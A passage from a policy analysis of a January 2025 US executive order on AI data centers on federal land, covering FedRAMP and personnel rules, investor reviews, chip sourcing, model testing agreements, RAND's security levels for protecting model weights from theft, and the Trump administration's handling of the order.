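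In January 2025, FedRAMP required providers to report any actual or potential security incident within an hour. New rules from June 2026 replace this with a set of deadlines, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The shortest deadline is 15 minutes, but providers now have to report only incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of "federal customer data". If a thief copied Alder's weights without touching any agency's data, these rules would not require Alder to report it. The hardware regulations would have needed their own reporting requirement to cover such a theft.

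Some FedRAMP High controls could have made it easier to steal the weights. Agencies need the cloud services they depend on to survive a fire or flood, so FedRAMP High requires an alternate processing site far enough away to avoid the same disaster. Duplicating a cluster that costs billions of dollars would make no sense. A smaller backup site would be affordable, but it would hold another copy of the weights and need equally strong protection. The word "appropriate" would have allowed the secretary to leave this requirement out.

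FedRAMP is also designed for fairly stable services. Under the rules in force in January 2025, providers had to give 30 days' notice before any significant change to their systems. The 2026 rules require advance notice, now 30 business days, only for changes that bring substantive new risks. Researchers at a frontier developer may rewrite parts of their training software every day, and some need close control over the hardware to get the most out of it. Alder could have met the controls by separating the experimental work from the systems that protect the weights, which would have been good practice anyway. A department that applied the change rules to the entire cluster would have slowed research for little benefit.

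It is also unclear who would have certified the cluster. The order required regulations to "conform with" FedRAMP's standards but didn't require Alder to obtain a FedRAMP authorization. Under the traditional route, an agency sponsors the service and approves it for its own use, but Alder's cluster might have had no government users for years. The Defense Department could have hired the same independent assessors and reviewed their findings itself, but the regulations would have had to provide for this. FedRAMP (2026) requires an applicant to supply an independent assessment no more than three months old, and the department could have adopted the same rule.

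The baseline would also have changed under the regulations. The 2026 rules renamed High as Class D. More importantly, FedRAMP removed most of the values it had written into the blanks in NIST's controls, along with nearly all of its extra guidance on them. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) explains that many of the old values came from defense and homeland security standards that predated commercial cloud services. It also argues that companies tend to treat a minimum as a maximum, so if a rule requires something every 30 days, they do it every 30 days even when they could do it daily.

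This is a fair criticism, and the change may well improve security for ordinary cloud services, because agencies can compare providers and switch. A department that had already leased land to Alder could not switch so easily. It could have held Alder to the values FedRAMP set under the older rules, but under the new ones Alder would propose its own, and department officials would need enough expertise to judge whether those were adequate for a frontier model.

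FedRAMP is replacing the older route. It will stop accepting new applications for that route after 11 June 2027, and existing certifications will probably end by 2029. The replacement relies more on automated evidence, and Class D providers must have at least four automated methods of checking each of FedRAMP's main security indicators. In July, FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot the new version of Class D in late 2026 and offer it formally in early 2027. It has scheduled the full proposed requirements for public comment on 14 October 2026. If the January order had survived, the Defense Department would have had to decide at its annual review whether to adopt the new version or write the old numbers into its own regulations.

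## Rules on staff, investors, suppliers and model testing

NIST's guidance and the planned hardware regulations dealt mainly with machines and data. Staff with the right access can defeat the protections on both, but the January order contained very little about them. It set no clearance, vetting or nationality rule for anyone working at a federal site.

The only explicit personnel condition in the Federal Register text requires bidders to include "personnel and material access requirements" of their own choosing in their security plans. When choosing winners, officials were to consider the "capabilities and acumen" of a bidder's scientists and engineers, which is about skill rather than trustworthiness. The standards clause might have brought some staff rules into the lease, since NIST's control catalogue covers screening employees and ending their access when they leave. But the catalogue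 leaves the screening criteria blank, so the department would still have had to set them.

### What a personnel plan could have contained

Federal practice for classified work gives some idea of what Alder could have proposed, though the order did not require Alder to copy it. The government's industrial security rule applies to companies that handle classified information, and CustomsMobile's copy has separate sections on employees' eligibility, security training, visits and subcontracting. One executive order behind the rule, Executive Order 12968 from 1995, makes access to classified information depend on a background investigation. Another, Executive Order 13587 from 2011, set up a government program against insider threats, meaning harm by people with legitimate access.

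For example, Alder might have sorted its jobs by how much damage each employee could do. A cook would need a badge and a basic criminal-record check. For an engineer who can change the training software, Alder might also check past employers, debts and foreign ties, and repeat the check every few years. Its security staff might ask questions if an engineer started opening checkpoints from projects she didn't work on. The rules on materials could ban personal phones and drives from the machine halls and require failed drives to be destroyed on site instead of returned to the manufacturer.

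However, Alder could not have matched the government's background investigations. Federal investigators normally clear a contractor's employees only if their work requires access to classified information, which most of Alder's staff would not have needed. Commercial checks can uncover a fake degree or a conviction, but they are unlikely to identify someone recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

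Restricting jobs by nationality would have been harder. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens, so a company that opened its site only to Americans might have struggled to recruit the best people. Section 1324b of Title 8 of the U.S. Code also generally forbids employers to turn away permanent residents for not being citizens, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. The January order did not, so if Alder had wanted a citizens-only rule for its most sensitive jobs, it would probably have needed the department to write one into the lease.

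### Reporting and excluding investors

Section 4(h)(vi) told the Departments of Defense and Energy to make lessees report on the capital that financed the infrastructure on the site and the AI models running there, "as appropriate to evaluate risks to national security". Lessees also had to limit any person's involvement, or the use of that person's money, if the relevant Secretary thought this appropriate on national-security grounds.

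The clause doesn't contain the word "foreign", so a secretary could have used it against an American investor. The power also covers anyone else's involvement in building, owning or running the infrastructure, or in developing, operating or using the models on it. A secretary could have told Alder to exclude a particular engineer, contractor or customer. Although most of the clause is about money, it was also the closest thing in the order to a vetting rule for staff.

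Biden left the procedure to the departments and set no minimum stake for reporting, no test for exclusion and no right of appeal. If Alder had been listed on a stock exchange, it could not have reported every shareholder, but the words "as appropriate" would have let the department set a threshold. The timing of an exclusion was a bigger problem. Bidders had to reveal their sources of funds during the competition, so officials could have objected to an investor early, but an objection halfway through construction could have stopped the project. Alder's lenders would therefore have wanted the lease to approve the existing investors and limit later reviews to new investors or new information.

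### Comparison with foreign ownership reviews

The government already had a way to review foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) at companies doing classified work. Under the regulation in eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, an American company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm work on a classified contract. The power can come from shares, a contract or the right to influence board appointments, and it counts even if the foreign interest isn't using it.

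Companies disclose their foreign interests on a government form. Officials then weigh eight factors together, including the company's record of espionage and unauthorized technology transfers, the sensitivity of the information it would see, and whether a foreign government owns part of it. A company under FOCI cannot receive classified information until it has agreed to measures that deal with the risk. For foreign ownership, the main ones are:

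- a board resolution, for a foreign shareholder who cannot appoint a director, which formally excludes the shareholder from classified information. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, guidance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, gives the example of a British national with 10% of the voting stock;
- a security control agreement, for a foreign investor who has a right to board representation but doesn't effectively control the company. At least one US citizen with a security clearance must join the board as an outside director;
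- a special security agreement, for a foreign owner who does control the company. The owner keeps a voice on the board but not a majority;
- a voting trust or proxy agreement, under which US citizens approved by the government vote the foreign owner's shares.

Suppose a foreign government's investment fund had owned 8% of Alder, with no right to appoint a director. If Alder had wanted classified work, a board resolution might have been enough, although officials would have scrutinized a government shareholder more closely than a private one. Under section 4(h)(vi), the secretary could have asked for the same resolution or told Alder to stop using the fund's money. The secretary could also have objected to a lender with no influence over Alder, because the clause covers capital whether or not it brings control.

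FOCI reviews follow a settled procedure. Companies know which form to fill in and which measures officials are likely to accept, and they can appeal. Their boards must also report on compliance every year. A department applying section 4(h)(vi) would have been wise to adopt most of this procedure.

But the established review would not have covered Alder's ordinary commercial work, because model weights are not normally classified. Egan, Leiter and Sullivan (2024) explain in *Declassified* that the Defense Department's FOCI rules had focused narrowly on companies needing classified information. Foreign ownership of companies doing unclassified government work was largely unregulated, except through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews certain foreign investments in American businesses. Section 4(h)(vi) would have filled this gap on federal sites.

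The Defense Department is now trying to fill part of this gap for its contractors. Its proposed rule of May 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) would extend FOCI disclosure to unclassified contracts above $5 million and require contractors to deal with any risks within 90 days. The department calls the lack of visibility into such companies' owners "a significant vulnerability", as quoted by the law firm Venable (2026). The comment period closed on 6 July, and the rule is not yet final, according to Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Unclassified Defense Contractors*.

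Even if the department adopts the proposed rule, the rule will not replace section 4(h)(vi), because it covers purchases and leasing land to Alder is not a purchase. Buying access to Alder's models would probably count as buying a commercial service, which the proposal exempts unless a designated senior official finds a national-security risk. The department had not yet designated that official when it published the proposal.

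The department estimates that a company would need about ten minutes to check the disclosures before each offer, but its calculations exclude the cost of dealing with FOCI. For Alder too, replacing an investor could have been far more expensive than reporting one.

### American-made chips

Section 4(h)(x) gave developers a choice between buying an "appropriate share" of their most advanced processors from American factories and carrying out a plan to qualify American-made chips for their data centers as soon as practicable. Qualifying a chip means testing whether it performs reliably enough for its intended use. The departments would have set the share, measured by value, after consulting the Commerce Department. A qualification plan needed a secretary's approval.

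This condition mainly protected against losing access to chips. Factories in Taiwan made most of the world's leading AI processors in January 2025, so a blockade or war could have cut off the supply. Making a processor in the United States also removes one opportunity for tampering abroad, but the chip may still leave the country for packaging, when a factory joins it to memory and other parts. The condition covered only advanced logic chips, so the memory could come from anywhere. The supply-chain standards in the lease would have had to address tampering more generally.

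The chip condition applied to AI developers "owning and operating" a data center, whereas most of the neighboring clauses applied to companies "owning or operating" one. Read literally, the condition would not have covered a developer that rented a data center from another company, which the order expressly allowed. This may be another drafting mistake, but the departments could have corrected it in the lease.

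The January order's condition was far more flexible than a strict domestic-content rule, which would probably have met resistance. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, drafted a clause for language-model contracts that banned AI components made, developed or controlled by non-American entities. Industry heavily criticized the draft, and the agency dropped the ban in June, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

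The Trump administration has also looked to tariffs to encourage American chipmaking. Carahsoft's *Guidance Executive Order 14272*, a technology vendor's summary, describes a measure that required the Secretary of Commerce to update the president on AI data center chips by 1 July 2026, so that he could decide whether to change the tariffs. Unlike Biden's condition, which would have affected only companies on federal land, tariffs affect everyone who imports the chips.

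### The supply-chain report

Section 9(f) required the Secretary of Commerce to send the president a report on supply-chain risks to the whole American data center industry. The report had to cover construction materials, electronics, emerging technologies, and the power plants and transmission lines that data centers need, and recommend government action. The report would have placed no duty on lessees, though the departments could have used it to decide what to ask of them.

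Commerce was also to keep looking beyond espionage for risks that might "undermine the success" of the industry, including its success in commercializing new technology. A shortage of electrical transformers would therefore have mattered, as well as a compromised network card.

The report was due on 13 July 2025. Ten days later, section 4 of Trump's July order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), revoked the January order. No public copy of the report appears to exist. Commerce may have missed the deadline, or it may have sent the report privately, since the January order didn't require publication.

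### Testing the models

Even if Alder had prevented every theft, its model could still have been dangerous. A paying customer might use it to plan a cyberattack, for example, or the model might behave in ways its developers had not intended. Locks and encryption do not prevent such dangers, so section 2(a) of the January order treats them separately from laboratory security.

Section 4(h)(v) was the main attempt to write model testing into the leases. Companies owning or operating frontier data centers would have had to sign a memorandum of understanding with AISI to research and evaluate models together and assess "national-security or other significant risks". AISI might, for instance, have measured how much a model helps someone break into a computer network. The agreement would have covered models developed, acquired, modified, run or stored at the site, including those trained elsewhere.

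AISI had announced voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The lease would have made such an agreement compulsory for companies on federal land, but would not necessarily have made the testing rigorous. A memorandum of understanding usually records what the parties intend to do and often isn't legally binding. The order didn't require Alder to share a model before releasing it, pass any test, or delay a release if AISI found something alarming. The departments could have added these duties, but a company that could build on private land instead might have refused them.

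Another problem was that Alder, as the data center's owner, would have signed the agreement, but its tenant Birch might have developed the model. A company that rents out computing power may have no right to show its customers' models to anyone, so Alder would have needed Birch's permission, preferably in the rental contract, before AISI could test the model.

Testing also creates some security risk. If Alder sent AISI a copy of the weights, thieves would have another target. AISI could avoid this for many tests by querying the model on Alder's servers, although some research requires access to the weights. Test results could also have helped to decide how much protection the weights needed, since a model that is very good at cyberattacks is worth more to a hostile government. The order didn't require anyone to adjust the security terms based on those results.

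Section 4(h)(vii) added recurring assessments of models' "national-security implications". These would have been narrower than AISI's evaluations in covering only models developed on federal sites, but broader in applying to all AI data centers on those sites, not just frontier ones. The word "implications" also covers opportunities, so officials could have assessed a model's usefulness to the military as well as its dangers.

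### Government access to models

Section 4(h)(vii) also required lessees to commit to giving the government access to their models and to "critical resources derivative of such models", which might include a version adapted for analyzing intelligence. Companies had to avoid, as far as feasible, locking the government into one supplier. They could provide access without handing over a copy of the weights. Alder, for example, could have run the model for the government on its own servers, provided they were suitable for the work.

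Biden tied the price to market rates but didn't specify what the government could use the models for. A later dispute shows that this gap could have become serious. After Anthropic refused a contract term from the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld that decision under a law on the security of federal purchases, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. In August a California district court had struck down a separate designation under a narrower law.

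If Alder had refused a similar term, the department might also have accused it of breaking its lease. Alder would have had more to lose than a customer because it would have promised access before seeing the contract. It could have answered that section 4(h)(vii) called for "appropriate safeguards" on national-security uses and left the purchase to procurement law. To avoid this dispute, Alder's lawyers should have asked for a list of permitted uses before it signed the lease.

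## How far the conditions would have stopped theft by a foreign state

Whether the January order's conditions were strong enough depends on who is trying to steal the weights, and the order doesn't specify an attacker. Judged against *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the best available benchmark, the conditions would probably have kept out most criminals, but not a foreign state that made stealing Alder's model a priority.

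### RAND's five levels

Researchers at RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal model weights. These include ordinary hacking, bribing an employee, tampering with equipment before delivery, picking up the faint signals that computers emit, and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods, and some are cheap. For example, a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180.

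The experts also estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. Eight methods were probably beyond criminals and disgruntled employees but within reach of capable states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them.

RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. Even if a company's security is otherwise comprehensive, a thief can steal a poorly protected extra copy of the weights. If Alder had kept a second copy at its headquarters, where the hardware regulations didn't apply, a sensible thief would have targeted that copy instead of the one on the Army base.

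The study defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Encrypted weights, multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside penetration tests, NIST's Secure Software Development Framework |
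| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, background checks, NIST's SP 800-171 rules for contractors holding sensitive government information |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, a ban on phones near the weights, FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network, armed guards, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence |

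The top two security levels differ mainly in how much priority the attacker gives an operation. SL4 covers operations that a leading cyber power can mount more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers the handful it considers most important. Stealing a frontier model could easily be one of that handful.

The scale is less reliable in its upper half. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale also covers only theft, whereas the January order also addressed sabotage.

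### What SL4 and SL5 require

At SL4, the weights sit on dedicated machines that connect to the outside world through simple, specialized hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs. At SL5, researchers who need direct access to the weights work behind an air gap, and several people must approve anything that leaves. Customers can use the model only through a tamperproof device that stores the weights and runs the model but cannot output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

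SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which a processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area of the hardware. The experts overwhelmingly supported this, although the technology was immature on AI chips and didn't protect against physical attacks. Gaps remained two years later. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the nonprofit SL5 Task Force, notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory.

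The staff rules at SL4 and SL5 go far beyond anything in the order. For employees with direct access to the weights, SL4 requires a program comparable to the one the military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. At SL5, nobody may work on the system alone, regardless of seniority.

According to RAND, no company could reach SL5 in 2024, and the necessary technology might take five years to develop and deploy. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, however, proposes a design for sites that only run finished models, and concludes that companies could build it today with proven technology. The design uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Its limited connectivity and fixed software make it much better suited to national-security work and pilot projects than to a public chatbot.

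### Where the order falls on the scale

The January order did not require an air gap or the isolation that the government uses for classified work. AISI could have chosen stricter standards for the leases, and the two secretaries could have added their own. Intelligence Community Directive 705, which covers rooms for handling the most sensitive intelligence, was already available as a suitable building standard. It comes from the office of the Director of National Intelligence, whom Commerce had to consult, but the order did not require officials to use it.

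FedRAMP High is one of about 40 measures that RAND adds at SL4, so a company could meet it and still have no hardware limit on outgoing data and no confidential computing. The Secure Software Development Framework belongs to SL2. NIST's AI profile appeared after RAND's study, so assigning it a level requires judgment. Its advice on indirect access and approval by more than one person resembles SL3, while its optional air gap belongs at a higher level. The order's power to exclude investors resembles an SL4 measure, since RAND includes investor vetting at that level and refers to the government's foreign-ownership guidelines.

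A lessee that met FedRAMP High and followed the NIST guidance conscientiously would probably have reached SL2, most of SL3 and parts of SL4, though this is a rough estimate. A lessee that treated the guidance as a paperwork exercise would have done worse. The SL5 Task Force plans to publish a detailed mapping from FedRAMP High to SL5, but its March 2026 draft doesn't include one.

The effect of the conditions would also have depended on how secure companies already were. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. If Alder was like most of them, the conditions might have raised its security by about one level, which would have been a real improvement but not enough to stop a determined foreign state.

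### How fast the weights could leave

If Alder's model has one trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, unlike in the earlier example, the weights occupy one terabyte. A connection of one gigabit per second carries 125 megabytes a second, so a thief who has reached the weights and can use the whole connection needs about 2.2 hours to copy them. The order did not require a cap on outgoing data, but if hardware at the edge of the site let out only one gigabyte a day, the same theft would take 1,000 days, and the model would probably be obsolete by then.

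The cap protects a model less than it appears to. RAND notes that a model can still perform decently with only four bits per parameter, which would cut the time needed to steal it to 500 days. Part of a model may also be worth stealing, and thieves may find other ways to reduce the amount of data they need. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size, and stealing a tenth would take 100 days.

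RAND's suggested limit for SL4 is stricter, allowing perhaps 5% of the weights' size to leave in a year. For Alder's model that is 50 gigabytes, about a seventh of what the one-gigabyte cap would allow. At that rate, even the 100-gigabyte version would take two years to steal. The SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month is looser for a model of this size, but SL5 also requires the air gap and the approvals.

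A physical cap is useful mainly because it still works after an attacker has broken through every other defense. Its main drawback is that it also slows legitimate traffic. At six bytes a word, one gigabyte holds about 170 million words, enough to send 1,000 words each to 170,000 users. A popular chatbot would need far more, so a cap this tight makes sense only for a site that trains models or serves few customers.

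Alder would also have had to get its own finished model out. Thiergart and colleagues would have staff carry large transfers on encrypted drives. That is manageable for an occasional release, but it is a serious obstacle to training one model across several sites, which have to exchange data constantly. The draft lists this as an unsolved problem. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought output limits in general were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive.

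A cap does even less to protect the methods used to build a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the 2024 study, keeps the original levels for weights and adds five for these methods. It identifies 44 ways to steal them, including casual conversations and conference talks. The methods are valuable because better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. The standards clause would have covered code and documents at Alder's site, but a researcher can remember an idea and share it elsewhere.

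### Too weak, or a reasonable start

Fist and Datta thought the order too weak and wanted protection against the most sophisticated attackers, roughly SL5. But nobody could have met SL5 in January 2025. If a lease had demanded it immediately, either no company would have signed or the department would have had to ignore breaches of the lease.

However, this reply doesn't address timing. The first draft of the SL5 standard focuses on buildings, hardware and staff programs because, as Thiergart and colleagues explain, companies cannot add them at short notice. They aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, as protection against operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Alder was supposed to break ground by January 2026. If its plans had left no room for shielded halls or a separate network for the weights, a later upgrade might have required rebuilding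 much of the site. The order could have required a design that Alder could upgrade to SL5 later, without requiring SL5 from the start. The lack of such a requirement was probably the order's most serious weakness against a foreign state.

The choice of standards is also open to criticism. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, finds that the most widely used standards were not designed for AI training. They focus on traffic entering and leaving a data center, but most traffic in a training cluster moves between its chips, often too fast for normal monitoring tools. The network that manages the servers is another weak point, because an attacker who takes it over may be able to spread through the whole cluster.

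Yet FAI recommends starting with NIST's high-impact controls, the family FedRAMP High uses, and adding protections for AI. Thiergart and colleagues also built their draft on NIST's catalogue. Both choices support the view that the January order was a workable first step, since it combined a familiar baseline with new guidelines from AISI and annual reviews of the hardware rules.

RAND lists several urgent measures that companies could mostly put in place within about a year: keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, watching for insider threats, and hiring skilled outsiders to attempt a theft. Commerce could have required all of these well before the end of 2027, the target date for full operation.

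The order was a first step that depended on follow-up, but it set no deadline for AISI's guidelines and no security level that lessees had to reach by any date. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes voluntary standards for protection against tampering that tie each level to a kind of attacker, using RAND's scale. A similar target in the order, such as SL4 by the time a site opened, would have let officials check whether security was improving fast enough. NIST did not publish *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), its own draft analysis of the security gaps in AI data centers, until July 2026.

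### The risk of driving companies to private land

Stricter terms could have pushed Alder onto private land, where the government would have had no lease through which to protect the weights. Fist and Datta had warned that strong security could make companies less competitive, and some of RAND's experts thought the top security levels would hurt productivity and collaboration too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top levels for protecting methods to restrict researchers' travel and communication, which could make researchers harder to recruit.

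The argument that security requirements would drive companies away is much stronger against SL5 than against the conditions Biden set. Large cloud companies already knew how to meet FedRAMP High, and a developer that wanted to sell to the government might have needed it anyway. The security conditions alone would probably have deterred few companies. The clean-power rule looks like a bigger deterrent, since it affected both the cost of a site and how soon it could open.

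*Special Compute Zones*, by Fist and Datta, proposed offering companies help with permits and energy in exchange for strong security, with enough help to make the exchange worthwhile. But the order's help with permits was uncertain, so the departments had little leverage to ask for an air gap.

The conditions could still have included measures that burden researchers less. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some wanted to cut the number to the low tens. RAND suggests that companies can ease this conflict with software that lets researchers run and adjust a model without reading the weights directly. Alder would have had to rewrite some of its tools, because popular programs for debugging and studying models need full access. That would have been a considerable burden, but probably a much smaller one than cutting the whole site off from the internet.

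## How the Trump administration handled the order, January to July 2025

The Trump administration left the January order in force for six months but carried out little of it. The Energy Department identified possible sites and asked companies for comments on them. Neither the Energy Department nor the Defense Department opened the competition that Biden had scheduled for March 2025, so no company could win a lease or become bound by the security conditions.

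### The revocation of Executive Order 14110

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which contained more than 100 requirements for federal agencies, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. He did so through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, a copy of the notes to the U.S. Code. The list of revocations didn't include the January order, then six days old, although its standards clause relied on NIST's work under the 2023 order.

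Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which put that work in doubt. He told his advisers on technology, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance". The review covered NIST's AI profile, the only likely source of lease standards that explicitly addressed model weights. Commerce could have defended the profile, since the new policy also lists national security among its goals and letting a rival steal American models would not serve American dominance. But an official choosing lease standards that spring could not have been sure the profile would survive.

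Executive Order 14179 also gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The infrastructure order relied on one of them, M-24-18, for its rule against locking the government into a single model supplier. GAO notes that the office later issued two new memoranda.

Trump seems to have kept the January order because he liked the idea of using federal land. Roll Call's *Biden opens federal land for AI development* (2025) had grouped the order with the climate measures Trump planned to revoke, noting that Biden mentions "clean power" a dozen times. Yet in his first week Trump told reporters, "I'd like to see federal lands opened up for data centers." Shivaram (2025), in *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies*, described this as rare common ground between the two administrations. The remarks she quotes are about land and competition with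 China, and don't mention what companies would have to do to protect their models.

### What happened at each deadline

Biden had given the two departments three main dates. The table compares them with what each department is publicly known to have done.

| Deadline in 2025 | Task | Energy Department | Defense Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Identify at least three sites each, if possible | Announced 16 sites on 3 April | No public list known before the revocation |
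| 31 March | Open the competition | Published a request for information on 7 April | No competition before the revocation |
| 30 June | Announce any winners | None, since there was no competition | None, since there was no competition |
| 30 June | Write a framework for leases | None known | None known |

It's unclear whether either department missed the February deadline, because the secretaries only had to identify sites by then and did not have to announce them until they opened the competition. Neelesh Nerurkar, the Energy Department's director of infrastructure policy, signed the document listing its 16 sites on 21 March. The department could easily have chosen three of them by the end of February without announcing them.

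The Defense Department's work is harder to trace, but the Air Force had been studying possible locations since early 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*. The magazine attributes the study to an order Trump signed in January, but the words it quotes come from his July order. The study was probably an attempt to carry out Biden's January order, which fits the date much better. The Air Force did not name its five bases until October.

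Both departments missed the March deadline. Nerurkar signed the request for information ten days before the competition was due to open, so by then the Energy Department had apparently decided to consult the industry first. That may have been sensible, because new leaders had just taken over and the order gave companies only 30 days to bid on sites they might never have seen. Missing the deadline also had no legal consequences.

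The delay held up other work. Biden had told the Defense Department to finish its general environmental review of AI data centers on the day the competition closed, or as soon as possible afterwards, so without a competition the review had no due date. The departments were also supposed to start consulting tribes within 30 days of choosing winners, but they never chose any.

### The Energy Department's request for information

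Agencies use requests for information to consult the public before deciding what to offer. The Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) states that it "does not constitute a solicitation", and the department would not accept proposals through it. Responses were due on 7 May.

The department wanted construction to start by the end of 2025 and operation to start by the end of 2027. The targets in Biden's January order were almost the same, except that he wanted full-capacity operation by the end of 2027. The department expected to grant a long-term ground lease or an easement, which is a right to use land without leasing it. As its legal basis, it cited section 161g of the Atomic Energy Act and a statute on easements, but not section 7256, which limits initial lease terms to ten years.

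The request cites Executive Order 14179 as its policy basis and does not mention Biden's January order. The press release, the Department of Energy's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025), also cites Trump's order on American energy but not Biden's order. However, Axios' *DOE eyes 16 federal sites for possible AI data centers* (2025) traced the idea to Biden's order, and Bisnow's *DOE Announces Plan For Data Centers On Federal Land* described the department as moving a Biden-era initiative forward.

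Judging by the wording of the request, staff at the laboratories had probably been gathering information for Biden's January order, and headquarters then published it under Trump's Executive Order 14179. The request repeats several of Biden's cost terms: the companies might have to pay for everything, including transmission providers' costs, and could count in-kind contributions toward their payments. The site descriptions are stronger evidence. Three use the word "frontier", which the January order defines and Trump's order doesn't use. The description of the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee says development there "poses no national security concerns", which addresses one of Biden's criteria for choosing sites.

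The sites varied widely in size and power supply. Idaho National Laboratory covers 890 square miles, while Sandia National Laboratories offered two plots of about nine acres each. The former uranium plant at Paducah, Kentucky, was designed for up to three gigawatts of power. Los Alamos could supply only 100 megawatts without new generation, and would have had to share that with its own supercomputers. Only the larger sites could have hosted the gigawatt-scale data centers that the Biden White House had promised.

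Physical protection varied just as much. The Kansas City site already had a security fence, a controlled gate and roving patrols, and Sandia sits on an Air Force base. The land offered near Pacific Northwest National Laboratory belonged to the city of Richland, Washington, which had received it from the department in 2015. The January order covered only federal land, so its lease terms would not have applied there unless the government took the land back. Princeton's laboratory occupies part of a campus that also has commercial tenants and open space. The cost of guards and fences would have differed greatly between these sites, and a common security standard would have mattered most at the open sites.

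### What the department asked about security

The Energy Department asked 50-odd questions in ten categories, and only one was directly about data center security. In that question, the first in category 9, the department asked what challenges, "including but not limited to timeline, physical security, and cybersecurity", companies might face on its land. It also mentioned security when discussing nuclear reactors and power grid research, and promised to include information about security and access restrictions in any later solicitation.

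Biden had wanted bidders to explain how they would protect their models, but the department now asked instead whether security might hinder construction. It didn't ask about model weights, staff vetting, investors or model testing, or which standards a lease should require.

The department's questions loosely reflected two of Biden's other conditions. It asked which components, including advanced chips, American factories could supply, but listed this question under economic opportunities. It also asked whether companies would share computing power with researchers, whereas Biden had wanted them to offer spare capacity to start-ups.

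A request for information is an early step, and a department can leave its security terms for the lease. But companies would normally expect some hint of expensive conditions. The department's example of possible lease terms came from an earlier program for generating clean energy on its land. According to Perkins Coie's *Trump Administration Makes Move To Build AI Infrastructure on Federal Lands*, that program had led the department to select several solar projects on three sites. Solar farms need some protection from intruders and hackers, but they don't hold anything comparable to a trillion-parameter model that could be stolen.

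Perkins Coie, a law firm, called the request "largely consistent" with the January order, except that it lacked a clean-energy requirement. That description was fair for the land program, but it would have given a developer very little information about the likely security terms.

Anyone could still recommend stronger terms. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank, did so on the last day for responses. In FDD's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), it urged the department to:

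- require "secure-by-design" practices for all infrastructure, including software bills of materials, which list the components of a program so that its owner can find vulnerable or malicious ones;
- pair data centers with protected power plants on site, and separate their control networks so that an intruder in one system can't move into the next;
- make developers plan for a cyberattack and extreme weather striking together, with manual controls to fall back on;
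- set up national facilities for testing AI models against attacks such as data poisoning.

FDD also noted that sensors and large batteries often cannot check who is sending them commands, so an attacker could use them to disrupt the site. A cloud standard could easily miss this weakness. Most of FDD's advice is about sabotage and reliability. It doesn't mention model weights, and a company could have followed all of it while leaving the weights exposed to a dishonest employee. FDD's proposals would have complemented the January order's standards clause but couldn't have replaced it.

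The department said it would not publish the responses as a collection, although it might release individual ones. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many companies supported or opposed security conditions.

### From AISI to CAISI

The January order assigned AISI to help choose the security standards for federal sites and to sign model-testing agreements with lessees there. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which remained part of NIST. Lutnick said people had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he also wanted the center to help keep commercial AI systems secure.

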